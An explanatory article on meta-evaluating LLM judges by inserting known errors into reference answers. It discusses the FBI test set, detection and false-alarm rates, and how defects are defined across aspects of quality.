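# Testing LLM judges with errors inserted into reference answers

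## LLM judges and test sets with inserted errors

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that grades text, most often the answers of other language models. A developer puts a question, an answer and grading instructions into a prompt, and the model returns a score, a label or a choice, often with a short explanation. Companies and researchers use these verdicts to rank models, monitor the quality of a running product and decide whether to switch to a newer model.

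An LLM judge can be wrong, so it needs to be tested too. One way is to insert a known error into a good answer and check whether the judge scores the altered version lower.

### What a judge does

LLM judges came into use because open-ended answers are hard to grade with a program. Older measures such as BLEU and ROUGE count the words an answer shares with a reference answer, which works badly when many wordings would be correct. Human readers can handle varied wording, but they are slow and expensive.

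Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, express LLM judging as E ← P(x ⊕ C), where x is the material to grade, C is the context around it (mainly the prompt template), ⊕ combines the two, P is the language model and E is the resulting evaluation. The verdict therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model. The same model with a different rubric, or list of grading criteria, is in effect a different judge, so a test result for one may not hold for the other.

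*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), an early systematic study, describes three common ways of using a judge. In one of these, single-answer scoring, the judge sees one question and one answer and gives a score, say from 1 to 10. A yes-or-no verdict is a score on a two-point scale. This method takes little compute, but two answers of slightly different quality may get the same score, and scores can shift when the developer changes the judge model.

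In pairwise comparison, the judge sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie. Small differences are easier to see side by side. But the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of systems, from 45 pairs for 10 systems to 4,950 for 100. The verdict can also depend on the order of the answers. When Zheng and colleagues swapped the order of two very similar answers, GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict in only 65% of cases, and the other two judges were less consistent.

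In reference-guided scoring, the prompt also contains an answer that the judge should treat as correct. This helps most when the judge cannot reliably work out the answer itself, or can but is misled. Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 on ten mathematics questions, showing it each pair of answers in both orders. With the ordinary prompt, it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials. This fell to 3 of 20 when they first had GPT-4 solve the problem separately and then put its solution into the prompt. GPT-4 is an old model now, but *RAVEL* (2026), a study of text written by language models, also found that a high-quality reference improved its judge's agreement with human raters more than any other part of the prompt.

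### Testing a judge against people

Meta-evaluation tests an evaluator, here by comparing an LLM judge's verdicts with labels that the tester takes as correct. Usually people supply the labels, and the result measures the judge's agreement with them.

Zheng and colleagues collected about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students, on answers from six chatbots. They defined agreement as the probability that two randomly chosen judges, one of each type, give the same verdict on a randomly chosen question. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time, and people agreed with each other 81% of the time. Including ties, the figures were 66% and 63%. Results like these are the usual argument for trusting an LLM judge.

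For numerical scores, other studies often compute a rank correlation, which is high when the judge and the human raters put the answers in a similar order. For labels, they often use Cohen's kappa, κ = (p − c) / (1 − c), where p is the observed agreement and c is the agreement expected by chance.

All of these need human labels, and good ones are expensive. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 51 lawyers spend 242 hours assessing model-written documents for 30 legal tasks. They valued that time at about $48,500, although many of the hours were unpaid. In medicine, *Metric Match* (2026) gives a rate of up to $500 an hour for an expert oncologist. Eigler, Libovický and Hurych (2026) point out in *LLM as a Meta-Judge* that testers also have to renew labels as systems change, and that most existing labels cover only English.

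An agreement figure mostly doesn't show the developer what the judge misses, which makes the cost harder to accept. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) argue in *Catching One in Five* that agreement studies answer "does the judge rank like a human?" but leave open "what does the judge miss?"

A judge can have high overall accuracy and still miss most errors. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models judge feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. Most of the judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so a judge exactly at those two limits would have an overall accuracy of about 91% (0.925 × 0.96 + 0.075 × 0.25), slightly below the 92.5% it would get by accepting everything.

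Kappa for the same judge is about 0.24, which would at least make a tester suspicious, but the tester could not learn from it whether the judge was accepting bad feedback or rejecting good feedback. *UDHRBench* (2026), a benchmark on human rights, found reasonably high consistency between LLM judges and human labels, but the judges erred in different ways. Grok, Gemini and Fanar missed violations more often than they raised false alarms, while ChatGPT did the opposite.

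Separating misses from false alarms does not identify the kind of error, which people also find hard to label. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), LLM judges agreed with human annotators on whether an answer was correct (κ of 0.79 to 0.81) about as well as the annotators agreed with each other (0.80). Agreement on the type of response was only 0.38 to 0.52 between judges and annotators, and at most 0.41 between two humans using the 13 error types. Some labelling schemes also cannot reveal misses. To save effort, the annotators for *Counsel* (2026), a dataset on judging AI agents, reviewed only the passages that a judge had flagged, so they never saw errors that no judge had noticed.

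### Making the errors instead of finding them

The alternative is to insert errors deliberately. A builder starts with a question and a reference answer, meaning an answer taken as good, and inserts one defect into a copy of that answer. Each test item consists of the question, the reference answer and the altered answer. The builder knows from making the item that its label is "the reference is better", and also knows the kind of error, which human annotators struggle to agree on.

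Suppose the question is "When did Apollo 11 land, and who walked on the Moon?" The reference answer is "Apollo 11 landed on the Moon on 20 July 1969. Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin walked on the surface, while Michael Collins stayed in orbit." The table gives three defects, each in a different aspect of quality (such as factual accuracy or coherence), and one harmless change.

| Edit | Altered text | What changed |
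|---|---|---|
| Factual defect | Apollo 11 landed on the Moon on 20 July 1968. Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin walked on the surface, while Michael Collins stayed in orbit. | The year is wrong |
| Coherence defect | Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin walked on the surface. Apollo 11 landed on the Moon on 20 July 1969. Meanwhile, Michael Collins stayed in orbit. | Every fact survives, but the landing now comes after the walk and splits the contrast between the astronauts |
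| Relevance defect | Apollo 11 landed on the Moon on 20 July 1969. The Saturn V rocket that launched it was about 111 metres tall. Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin walked on the surface, while Michael Collins stayed in orbit. | The new sentence is true but answers nothing in the question |
| Neutral edit | On 20 July 1969, Apollo 11 landed on the Moon. Buzz Aldrin and Neil Armstrong walked on its surface; Michael Collins remained in orbit. | Only the wording |

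The reference and the version with the wrong year form a minimal pair, meaning they differ only in the error being tested. Answers from two different chatbots would also differ in length, tone and detail, and any of these differences could explain a judge's preference. If the judge gives both versions in the minimal pair the same score, it has missed the error.

Some defects can't be inserted without changing the answer in other ways. The irrelevant Saturn V sentence also makes the answer longer, and some judges reward length. Zheng and colleagues padded 23 answers by repeating a list in other words, and two of their three judges each preferred the padded version 91.3% of the time (GPT-4 did so 8.7% of the time). A judge that doesn't penalise the Saturn V sentence may have failed to detect the irrelevance, or it may have detected it but rewarded the extra length anyway.

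A neutral edit is a change that should not affect quality, such as a faithful paraphrase. Neutral edits expose a judge that marks down every text that differs from the reference. Such a judge would catch all three defects in the table, but it would also mark down the paraphrase. A test therefore needs both the detection rate, which is the share of answers with inserted errors that the judge marks down or rejects, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of neutral edits that it wrongly marks down or rejects.

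The same triple works in all three judging modes. In single-answer scoring, the judge scores the reference and the altered answer separately, and the tester checks that the altered answer scores lower. In pairwise comparison, the judge should pick the reference. In reference-guided scoring, the judge grades the altered answer with the reference in view. This last task is easier because the judge can find the wrong year by comparing two dates, without knowing anything about Apollo 11. A high detection rate in this mode is therefore weak evidence that the judge would catch the same error without a reference.

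### Where the method came from

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) brought the idea from software testing to language models in *Beyond Accuracy*. They argued that a single accuracy figure makes it hard to see where a model fails, and proposed CheckList, a tool that organises many small tests by the ability each one probes. The edits above come directly from two of its test types. An invariance test makes a change that should not affect the output. For example, replacing one city with another in a tweet about an airline should not change the predicted sentiment. A directional expectation test makes a change with a known effect, such as adding "You are lame.", which should not make the predicted sentiment more positive. Google's commercial sentiment model failed 20.8% of the location tests and 34.6% of the tests that added negative phrases.

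Researchers soon used the same idea to test the programs that grade text. Gabriel, Celikyilmaz and colleagues (2020), in *GO FIGURE*, inserted up to three factual errors into reference summaries and checked whether measures of factual accuracy fell as they added errors. Some did not. Changing "increased" to "decreased", for example, can reverse a summary's meaning without changing its score on one variant of ROUGE. Sai, Dixit and colleagues (2021), in *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics*, designed each edit to make a text worse on one criterion. He, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, added ten random tokens (word fragments) to each passage. Scores on one version of MAUVE, a measure that compares machine text with human text, fell by 99.4% when the tokens were at the end of each passage, but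 by only 1.3% when they were at the start.

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 write deliberately flawed answers to 40 general questions, corrected them by hand, and asked GPT-4, Claude-1 and human annotators to compare them. They converted the verdicts into Elo ratings, the system used in chess, where higher is better. With GPT-4 as the judge, answers with several minor factual errors scored 1206, correct answers of half the length scored 1096, and full-length correct answers with grammatical mistakes scored 771. GPT-4 wrote each version from scratch, so the content varied along with the flaw and the answers were not minimal pairs. In *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists*, Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024) paired each altered answer in their FBI test set with its original, and added neutral edits.

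### What the label assumes

The method can do without human ratings of the edited answers only if each edit makes the answer worse, does so in the intended aspect, and lowers its quality enough that a good judge should react. Any of these conditions can fail, even for a two-sentence answer about Apollo 11.

Suppose the builder changes the date to 21 July 1969. It was already 21 July in Tokyo when the spacecraft landed, so the altered answer is arguably still correct. Or suppose the builder tries to damage coherence by writing that Armstrong and Aldrin walked on the surface "because" Collins stayed in orbit. That sentence makes a doubtful causal claim, so a judge that marks it down may be reacting to the facts rather than the coherence. Swapping the two sentences of the reference would technically be a coherence defect, but a reader who has just seen the question might not mind it, so the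 tester learns very little if a judge gives that version full marks.

Gabriel and colleagues claim only that the original summary is *at least as* factually consistent as the altered one. Editing the original guarantees this if the edit cannot improve the text, but it does not guarantee that the altered version is clearly worse. For this reason, He and colleagues, who look for a "commensurate drop" in the score, made their errors large enough to stand out from the original.

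For *JudgmentBench*, Yang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write legal documents under instructions to be excellent, good or intermediate, which set the intended ranking in advance. When lawyers compared two documents from different levels, they preferred the one from the higher level 66.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers estimated that about two thirds of that advantage over guessing was associated with length. They had deliberately chosen a subtle contrast, and they compared whole documents written to different standards rather than answers with single inserted errors. Still, about a third of the expert verdicts went against the intended ranking, and a judge that agreed with those verdicts would have been marked wrong.

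## A complete example: the FBI test set

Doddapaneni and colleagues built FBI in 2024 to find out which kinds of error LLM judges miss. Their paper won an Outstanding Paper Award at EMNLP, a leading conference on language processing, according to *FBI*, the code repository of AI4Bharat, the Indian research group behind the test set. FBI is a good example because it covers most steps of the method and the paper's appendix lists the counts behind the main results. Some of those counts support a different interpretation than the paper gives.

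### Building the test set

The team began with 1,809 English prompts from six existing test sets. They sorted these by hand into four aspects of quality (the paper calls them abilities) and sampled 100 prompts for each, adding mathematics problems from two other benchmarks. Too few prompts suited some of the instruction-following defects, so they wrote 200 more. The paper gives the total as 500 prompts, although these numbers seem to add up to 600.

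GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model, wrote the reference answers. The team checked a random quarter of them by hand and reported that their correctness was high, but gave no figure. They then defined 22 kinds of defect, based on mistakes that language models were known to make.

| Aspect | Altered answers | Kinds of defect |
|---|---|---|
| Long-form writing | 528 | Grammar; spelling; inconsistent tone or terms; wrong chronology; incoherence; vagueness or irrelevance |
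| Factual accuracy | 483 | Similar but false fact; wrong name; added false fact; wrong number; reversed fact; missing key fact |
| Instruction following | 379 | Doing less than asked; doing more than asked; ignoring the format; ignoring the requested order; false assumption about the request |
| Reasoning | 494 | Calculation error; miscopied number; wrong final answer after correct working; wrong unit; wrong formula |

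GPT-4-Turbo also wrote the altered answers, following separate instructions for each kind of defect, and had to explain each change. The team read a quarter of the output for each kind and revised the instructions until they were satisfied.

GPT-4-Turbo still failed in three ways. It sometimes strayed from the defect it was supposed to insert, sometimes made the wrong style of change, and sometimes explained the right error but left it out of the answer. For example, if GPT-4-Turbo explains that it changed the year of the Moon landing but the answer still gives 1969, a judge that scores the original and the supposedly altered answer the same is right, but the test would record a miss.

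Seventeen graduate students therefore reviewed every altered answer. They saw the prompt, the reference and the altered answer, with the differences highlighted. They accepted an alteration only if they thought it deserved a lower score, and they corrected by hand any answer where the error was wrong or missing. They also saw GPT-4-Turbo's reasons for considering the change an error, which may have made them more likely to agree. The paper doesn't report how often two reviewers agreed or how many answers needed correcting.

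This left 1,884 damaged answers. The team added 516 neutral edits, for a total of 2,400 items. Some of the neutral edits were paraphrases by Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, and people checked only a sample of these. The others were edits that GPT-4-Turbo had meant as errors but the reviewers considered harmless. Marking down one of those may be reasonable.

### Does a flawed reference matter?

Three quarters of the reference answers were not checked directly. Doddapaneni and colleagues argue that their quality is "not critical", because the test only measures whether the score moves in the right direction. An answer with a clear added error should score lower than the same answer without it, even if the original was imperfect.

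This is often true. If the Apollo 11 reference misspelled Michael Collins's name, changing the year to 1968 would still make it worse. But some defects make an answer worse only if the original was right. Reversing a false statement can make it true, and deleting a false statement improves the answer. A wrong solution to a mathematics problem may already get the lowest score, so a further calculation error cannot lower it. The reviewers would have caught some of these cases when they compared the two versions, but only if they noticed the mistake in the reference.

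The argument also doesn't cover reference-guided scoring. In that mode, the judge treats the reference as correct, so an error in it can mislead the judge directly. The measure is also different: whether the altered answer gets a perfect score, rather than how much the score changes. Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026) repeat the argument in a weaker form in *Seeing Isn't Believing*, a successor to FBI from the same group. They say references need to be "reasonably accurate and relevant".

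Even with a good reference, it can be unclear whether the altered answer is worse. One of the 22 defects is a false assumption about the request. With the most detailed pairwise prompt, GPT-4-Turbo preferred the altered answer in 65 of the 81 pairs with this defect and the reference in 2. It also favoured the altered answers under the other four pairwise prompts. For each of the other 21 defects, it preferred the altered answer at most three times under any prompt.

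Maybe GPT-4-Turbo too readily favors answers that invent assumptions, or maybe many of these alterations made the answer more helpful. Gemini 1.5 Pro's verdicts were too evenly split to settle this, with 25 for the reference and 20 for the altered answer. The explanation matters because excluding these 81 items lowers GPT-4-Turbo's miss rate for instruction following under that prompt from 61% to 51%.

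### Three definitions of a miss

FBI tests judges in all three modes, but defines a miss differently in each.

- In single-answer scoring, the judge misses an error if the altered answer doesn't score lower than the reference.
- In pairwise comparison, it misses the error unless it picks the reference in both orders.
- In reference-guided scoring, it misses the error only if it gives the altered answer a perfect score.

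Because of this, a lower miss rate in one mode doesn't show that the mode is better. Suppose a judge gives both the reference and the altered answer 8 out of 10. Single-answer scoring counts this as a miss, but reference-guided scoring counts the altered answer's 8 as a detection. A judge that never gave a 10 would have a perfect detection rate in reference-guided scoring, even if it ignored the content of the answers.

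The pairwise rule is also strict in counting indecision as a miss. When the prompt named the aspect to judge, GPT-4-Turbo missed 905 of the 1,884 errors. In 410 of those cases it called both answers good, and in 427 its verdict changed when the answers swapped places. It consistently preferred the damaged answer in only 67 cases, and 62 of those were the doubtful false assumptions.

Reference-guided scoring is also the easier task, especially in FBI, where each flawed answer is the reference with an error inserted. Khan and colleagues tested how much the shared wording helps by generating new references with different wording. On text answers about images, the miss rate rose from 15.1% to 18.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 21.8% to 23.1% for Qwen3.5, an Alibaba model. The effect is modest, but a paraphrase still contains the fact that the judge needs for the comparison.

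### What GPT-4-Turbo missed

GPT-4-Turbo wrote both sets of answers and was also the main judge. The table gives its miss rate for each aspect under eight of the eleven prompts. The last column gives the share of neutral edits that did not change its score or verdict (higher is better).

| Prompt | Long-form writing | Factual accuracy | Instruction following | Reasoning | Neutral edits left alone |
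|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score without explanation | 73% | 67% | 71% | 22% | 83% |
| Score with explanation (plain scoring) | 57% | 54% | 57% | 25% | 71% |
| Score with rubric | 85% | 73% | 80% | 33% | 96% |
| Score on a named aspect | 83% | 74% | 75% | 38% | 96% |
| Score on a named aspect with rubric | 86% | 76% | 77% | 37% | 97% |
| Pairwise on a named aspect | 64% | 44% | 59% | 27% | 71% |
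| Pairwise on a named aspect with rules | 64% | 42% | 61% | 32% | 72% |
| Score with reference | 26% | 11% | 49% | 4% | 63% |

(The paper prints 43% for reasoning in the fourth row, but its own counts, 186 misses in 494, give 38%.)

With plain scoring, GPT-4-Turbo missed more than half of the errors in every aspect except reasoning, where it missed a quarter. The two pairwise prompts shown, the best of the five, did better on factual accuracy but worse on long-form writing. When given a reference answer, GPT-4-Turbo missed only 4% of reasoning errors and 11% of factual errors, but still missed 49% of instruction-following errors.

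Among the best prompts, plain scoring missed 904 of the 1,884 errors (48%), and scoring with a reference missed 397 (21%). Doddapaneni and colleagues write that even the best models and prompts missed over 50% of errors on average. This overstates how many the best prompts missed, because the average only passes 50% when the weaker prompts are included.

Miss rates also varied widely between defects, which the averages don't show. With plain scoring, GPT-4-Turbo missed only 9 of 91 incoherent answers but 80 of 100 answers with spelling errors. Among the reasoning defects, it missed 44% of wrong final answers that followed correct working, compared with 14% to 23% for the other four. This looks like a real weakness, because a wrong final answer usually matters a lot to the person who asked.

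Errors of order are harder to interpret. Even when given the reference answer, GPT-4-Turbo gave perfect scores to 47 of 71 answers with the wrong chronology and to 39 of 49 that ignored a requested order. In the simplest pairwise test, it called both answers good in all 49 pairs that tested requested order. The model may fail to detect errors of order, or the changes may have been too slight to matter. FBI can't separate these explanations, because the reviewers recorded whether an error deserved a penalty but not how large the penalty should be. A spelling mistake in a long essay therefore counts as much as a wrong answer to a sum. Whether an unchanged score is always a mistake by the judge has to be decided at the scoring stage.

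### A rubric made the judge less reactive

Adding a rubric to plain scoring seems to have made GPT-4-Turbo a much worse judge. Its overall miss rate rose from 48% to 67%. Doddapaneni and colleagues suggest that extra criteria may not help a judge detect subtle errors.

But with the rubric, the judge also left its score unchanged for 96% of neutral edits, up from 71% (last column of the table). It reacted less to harmless changes as well as to errors. With plain scoring, it marked down 51% of damaged answers and changed its score for 29% of neutral edits, a gap of 22 percentage points. With the rubric, the figures were 33% and 4%, a gap of 29 points. So the judge caught fewer errors with the rubric, but by this simple measure it was slightly better at telling damage from harmless rewording.

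The two prompts using a rubric also had a scale of only 1 to 3. A judge might take off one point out of ten for a spelling mistake, but is unlikely to take off a third of the available marks. When the researchers widened the scale to 1 to 5, detection improved slightly. The rubric's effect also depended on the type of defect. Of 50 answers that did more than the prompt asked for, GPT-4-Turbo missed 19 with plain scoring but only 11 with the rubric.

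Asking for an explanation had roughly the opposite effect. It lowered the miss rate in three of the four aspects, but the share of neutral edits for which the judge kept its score unchanged fell from 83% to 71%. Explanations and rubrics both mostly changed how readily the judge altered its score, so a tester who looked only at the misses would wrongly conclude that explanations help and rubrics hurt.

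### A judge that rarely gave full marks

Llama-3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, had the best results of any judge given a reference answer. It missed 3% of errors in long-form writing, 1% in factual accuracy, and 5% each in instruction following and reasoning.

It also gave a perfect score to only 13% of the neutral edits. In this mode, an error counts as missed when the answer gets a perfect score, so a judge that rarely gives perfect scores will miss very few errors. Of the 458 answers with factual errors that it scored, 256 got 9 out of 10. Some of those scores may reflect real detections with a small penalty, but many harmless paraphrases must have lost a mark too.

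Overall, Llama-3-70B gave less than full marks to about 97% of the damaged answers it scored and 87% of the neutral edits, a gap of 10 points. GPT-4-Turbo did so for 79% and 37%, a gap of 42 points. It missed about six times as large a share of the errors as Llama-3-70B, but was far better at distinguishing damaged answers from neutral edits. High detection came with many false alarms in *C2-Faith* (2026) too, a benchmark of errors inserted into chains of reasoning, where the judge with the highest detection rate (94.7%) flagged 29.6% of correct steps.

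Llama-3-70B's results without a reference also need care, because the appendix lists miss rates above 100% for several defects. The calculation apparently subtracted missing verdicts from the total twice. Recalculating from the counts lowers the miss rates for plain scoring from 86% to 77% for long-form writing, from 95% to 87% for factual accuracy, from 90% to 74% for instruction following and from 71% to 65% for reasoning. Llama-3-70B still did worse than GPT-4-Turbo in every aspect, but by less than the printed rates indicate.

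### Errors that the judge mentioned but did not penalise

A judge may describe an error in its explanation but leave the score unchanged. To check for this, Doddapaneni and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older OpenAI model, the explanations from the cases that GPT-4-Turbo had missed and asked it whether each one mentioned any mistake.

With plain scoring, 140 of the 904 explanations for missed errors (15%) mentioned a mistake. Counting these as detections would lower the overall miss rate from 48% to 41%. The share was highest for reasoning, at 47 of 124, and lowest for factual accuracy, at 21 of 260. But when the prompt named the aspect to judge (for factual questions, whether the answer contained made-up content), the explanations mentioned a mistake in 111 of 356 missed factual errors. In those cases, part of the problem seems to be turning a criticism into a score.

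These figures probably overstate how often the judge found the inserted error. GPT-3.5-Turbo looked for any reported mistake, so a complaint about something else in the answer would also count. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) describes a stricter check, in which an explanation counts only if it identifies the inserted error, and not if it only says that one answer is more accurate or complains about a different error. This check is fairly easy on a test set with inserted errors, because the builder already has a description of each one.

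### Newer judges

No one appears to have published a rerun of FBI on judges released in 2025 or 2026. The code from AI4Bharat lists seven judge models, none newer than 2024. FBI's miss rates therefore describe models that are well out of date, so they shouldn't be quoted as the error rates of current judges.

The nearest substitute is the new test set by Khan and colleagues, which uses questions about images and requests to generate images. Its judges were Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5. On text answers about images, they missed 32% to 44% of inserted errors with plain scoring and 13% to 23% with the plain pairwise prompt. Khan and colleagues therefore recommend pairwise comparison. But across the four pairwise prompts, the judges rated the two answers as equal for only 12% to 23% of neutral edits, so much of the apparent advantage may come from judges picking a winner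 even when both answers are equally good.

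## Choosing the reference answers and defining the defects

Some of FBI's ambiguous results, such as GPT-4-Turbo's apparent preference for answers with false assumptions, come from decisions its builders made before altering any answers. Anyone building such a test must first choose the reference answers, then define each defect precisely enough that another person could insert it and predict which scores should fall.

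### Where the reference answers come from

A builder can commission reference answers from people, take them from an existing dataset or generate them with a model. Experts' answers usually cost the most. Answers in public datasets are often free, but many are too poor to serve as references. In *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) took 1,000 items from four datasets of news summaries, dialogue summaries, paraphrases and descriptions of data tables. (NLG stands for natural language generation.) The news summaries were often strings of highlights from an article, which tended to be incoherent or contain information missing from the article, so they had GPT-4 write new ones. They also had it write new paraphrases and improve the table descriptions. They kept the original dialogue summaries, which people had written.

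The FBI team's argument that flaws in a reference rarely matter is less convincing when a test targets a single aspect. Shuffling a summary that was already a loose string of highlights removes very little coherence, so a judge that leaves the score unchanged may be right. The reference therefore has to be good in the aspect the edit will damage. Hu and colleagues told GPT-4 to use short, simple sentences in the references, which left room for a later edit to make the text harder to read. They report that GPT-3.5 gave the references about 5 out of 5 on every aspect, so the scores had room to fall. But these scores are weak evidence of the references' quality, because GPT-3.5 was one of the judges under test.

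Most open questions also have many good answers. If a builder treats every departure from the reference as an error, correct alternatives will be labeled as errors too. An answer that dates the Moon landing to "July 1969" leaves out the day, but many readers would accept it. The label should depend on the question and the facts, not on the reference's wording. Sai and colleagues used datasets with several references for each item, so they could replace one correct reference with another, a neutral edit that should not lower the score. BERTScore, which compares texts using a language model's internal representations of their words, passed this test but missed many real errors.

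A published reference may also be in the judge's training data. The judge could then prefer the original because it recognises the wording, which would make the detection rate too high. *A Dual-Perspective NLG Meta-Evaluation Framework with Automatic Benchmark and Better Interpretability* (Hu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) gives this as one reason for building new test material. In that paper, GPT-4o wrote several versions of each reference, and an algorithm selected a varied set. Rewording doesn't remove the judge's knowledge of the facts, though. Any recent model has probably seen the date of Apollo 11 many times, for example. To test whether a judge can check facts rather than remember them, it is better to use recent or private documents, which can be included in the prompt.

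When a model writes the references, judges from the same model family may favour its text. The two versions in a minimal pair have nearly the same style, which should limit this effect. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, the GPT model that generated the test pairs ranked only sixth of seven judges on them.

### Turning an aspect into an edit

To insert a defect in a quality such as coherence, the test builder needs a specific operation that a person or program can carry out. Sai and colleagues wrote 34 such operations, which they call templates, covering 18 aspects of quality across six tasks: translation, summarisation, dialogue, question generation, image captioning and describing structured data in words.

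| Task | Aspect | Operation | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question generation | Answerability | Drop the question word | When was he born? | Was he born? |
| Summarisation | Clear references | Replace nouns with pronouns | Vaccines are being developed rapidly. | They are being developed rapidly. |
| Describing data | Correctness | Change a number | The cricketer was born in 1990. | The cricketer was born in 1950. |
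| Image captioning | Thoroughness | Drop objects | A small boy playing with a red ball | A small playing with a red |

They first checked whether people treat the aspects as separate. In existing human ratings, most pairs of aspects had a correlation below 0.5. The highest was 0.76, between how interesting and how enjoyable a chatbot was. If people's ratings of two aspects nearly always rise and fall together, it is hard to find an edit that affects only one of them. Experts' ratings of summaries were much less correlated across aspects than crowd workers' ratings.

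An edit should lower a score by a sensible amount, so Sai and colleagues compared the drop in a metric's score with the drop that people assign:

s = (h(p̂) − h(p)) − (f(p̂) − f(p))

Here p is the original text, p̂ is the altered text, h is the human score and f is the metric's score, with both scores on a scale from 0 to 1. Fifteen computer science graduates gave each template a penalty from 0 to 10. The human score is 1 for an original text, and 1 minus one-tenth of the template's average penalty for an altered text.

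Suppose people give the template that changes a number an average penalty of 7, so h falls from 1.00 to 0.30. A metric scores the sentence about the cricketer at 0.95 with the right year and 0.90 with the wrong one. Then s = (0.30 − 1.00) − (0.90 − 0.95) = −0.65. The negative value means the metric's score fell too little. Now suppose a synonym replaces one word, people give a penalty of 0.5, and the metric's score falls from 0.95 to 0.75. Then s = (0.95 − 1.00) − (0.75 − 0.95) = +0.15, so the metric's score fell too much. A value of zero means the two drops were equal.

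The formula is useful because it covers both defects and neutral edits, but the penalties it takes from human ratings are rough. Each template has one penalty, so changing 1990 to 1991 counts the same as changing it to 1950. The annotators also rated how much an edit would alter the "meaning/essence" of a sentence, which is an odd question for a fluency template because a spelling mistake can make a sentence less fluent without changing its meaning. The subtraction also assumes that a given drop means the same on both scales, so a metric that scores nearly every text between 0.8 and 1 will look insensitive even if it ranks the texts correctly.

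### When one edit damages several aspects

The last caption in the table is less thorough than the original, but it is also ungrammatical. A metric that only checked grammar would give it a lower score and so seem to detect the missing objects. Another template, for coverage of the data, turns "Beethoven was a German musician" into "Beethoven was a German musician and German musician". The new sentence keeps every fact but is obviously less fluent.

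Side effects can be harder to spot in longer answers. Suppose an answer says that Apollo 11 landed on the Moon in 1969, eight years after President Kennedy's 1961 speech to Congress. Changing 1969 to 1968 makes the answer contradict itself. A judge could catch the error by subtraction, without knowing when the landing took place, and would be right to lower the score for coherence as well.

A builder who shuffles sentences to damage coherence can also introduce a factual error. For example, a reference answer might read, "Apollo 11 lifted off on 16 July. Four days later, it landed on the Moon. Then it returned to Earth." Swapping the last two sentences makes the account false, because the spacecraft now returns to Earth before it lands on the Moon.

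Whether an edit counts as damage can depend on which aspect of the text the judge is grading. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Judge Should Know What Changed* that changing a text's formality is neutral if the judge is grading how well a claim fits its evidence, but not if it is grading tone. Whoever builds the test therefore has to predict an edit's effect on every aspect the judge will score.

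### Eighteen edits and eleven aspects

Hu and colleagues did this systematically in 2024. They had noticed that GPT-3.5's scores for one aspect of a summary sometimes matched human ratings of a different aspect better than human ratings of the same one. Its scores for different aspects were also more alike than people's. To find out whether the model was confusing the aspects, they read about 300 papers and organised 11 common aspects into a tree.

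Overall quality is at the top of the tree and divides into readability and adequacy (how well the text conveys what the task requires from the source). Readability covers coherence, simplicity and fluency, and fluency includes grammaticality. Adequacy covers informativeness and faithfulness to the source. The tree has separate aspects for the two ways a text can be unfaithful, contradicting the source and adding unsupported content. An edit should lower the score for the aspect it targets and for those above it in the tree. For example, a spelling mistake should affect grammaticality, fluency, readability and overall quality, but not faithfulness.

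They designed 18 alterations on this basis and applied all of them to each of the 1,000 references. Forty annotators then compared originals with altered versions. Their pooled verdicts agreed with the expected effect for 94.4% of the 198 combinations of alteration and aspect when the aspects were defined in detail, but for only 76.8% when the aspects were just named. The annotators made 23,040 judgements, but on only four original texts. That is enough to check whether the design makes sense, but not whether an edit had an unwanted side effect in any of the other 996 texts.

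The table shows how many points GPT-3.5 took off, on a scale from 1 to 5, for six of the alterations and six of the aspects. The intended aspect is in brackets.

| Alteration | Grammaticality | Coherence | Simplicity | No contradiction | No unsupported content | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes (grammaticality) | 3.65 | 1.16 | 1.30 | 1.22 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| Conflicting facts (no contradiction) | 2.78 | 2.91 | 2.54 | 3.68 | 3.41 | 2.52 |
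| Added details (no unsupported content) | 0.41 | 0.22 | 1.10 | 1.18 | 2.17 | 0.23 |
| Uncommon phrases (simplicity) | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.80 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Reordered sentences (coherence) | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| Deleted sentence (informativeness) | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.05 | −0.02 | 0.11 |

Conflicting facts lowered grammaticality scores by 2.78 points, but a false sentence can be grammatical, so the drop is hard to attribute to worse grammar. Added details are a less clear case. They lowered simplicity scores by 1.10 points, which Hu and colleagues did not expect, but their example inserts long clauses into short sentences and is harder to read. GPT-3.5's scores barely changed when sentences were reordered or deleted, even for the aspect that those edits should damage.

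The judges were 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo, and Prometheus, a smaller open model trained for grading, so these figures are out of date. GPT-4 detected defects better than GPT-3.5. A deleted sentence lowered its score for overall quality by 0.77 points, compared with 0.10 for GPT-3.5. But its scores were also more affected by defects in aspects it wasn't asked to score, especially grammatical errors and contradictions. Prometheus was the worst of the three in both respects.

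Better definitions hardly helped. GPT-3.5 behaved almost the same with definitions at five levels of detail, and it still overreacted to grammar and contradictions when the prompt contained no criterion. Telling the judges to consider only the stated aspect improved the results slightly and inconsistently.

### Do newer judges still mix up aspects?

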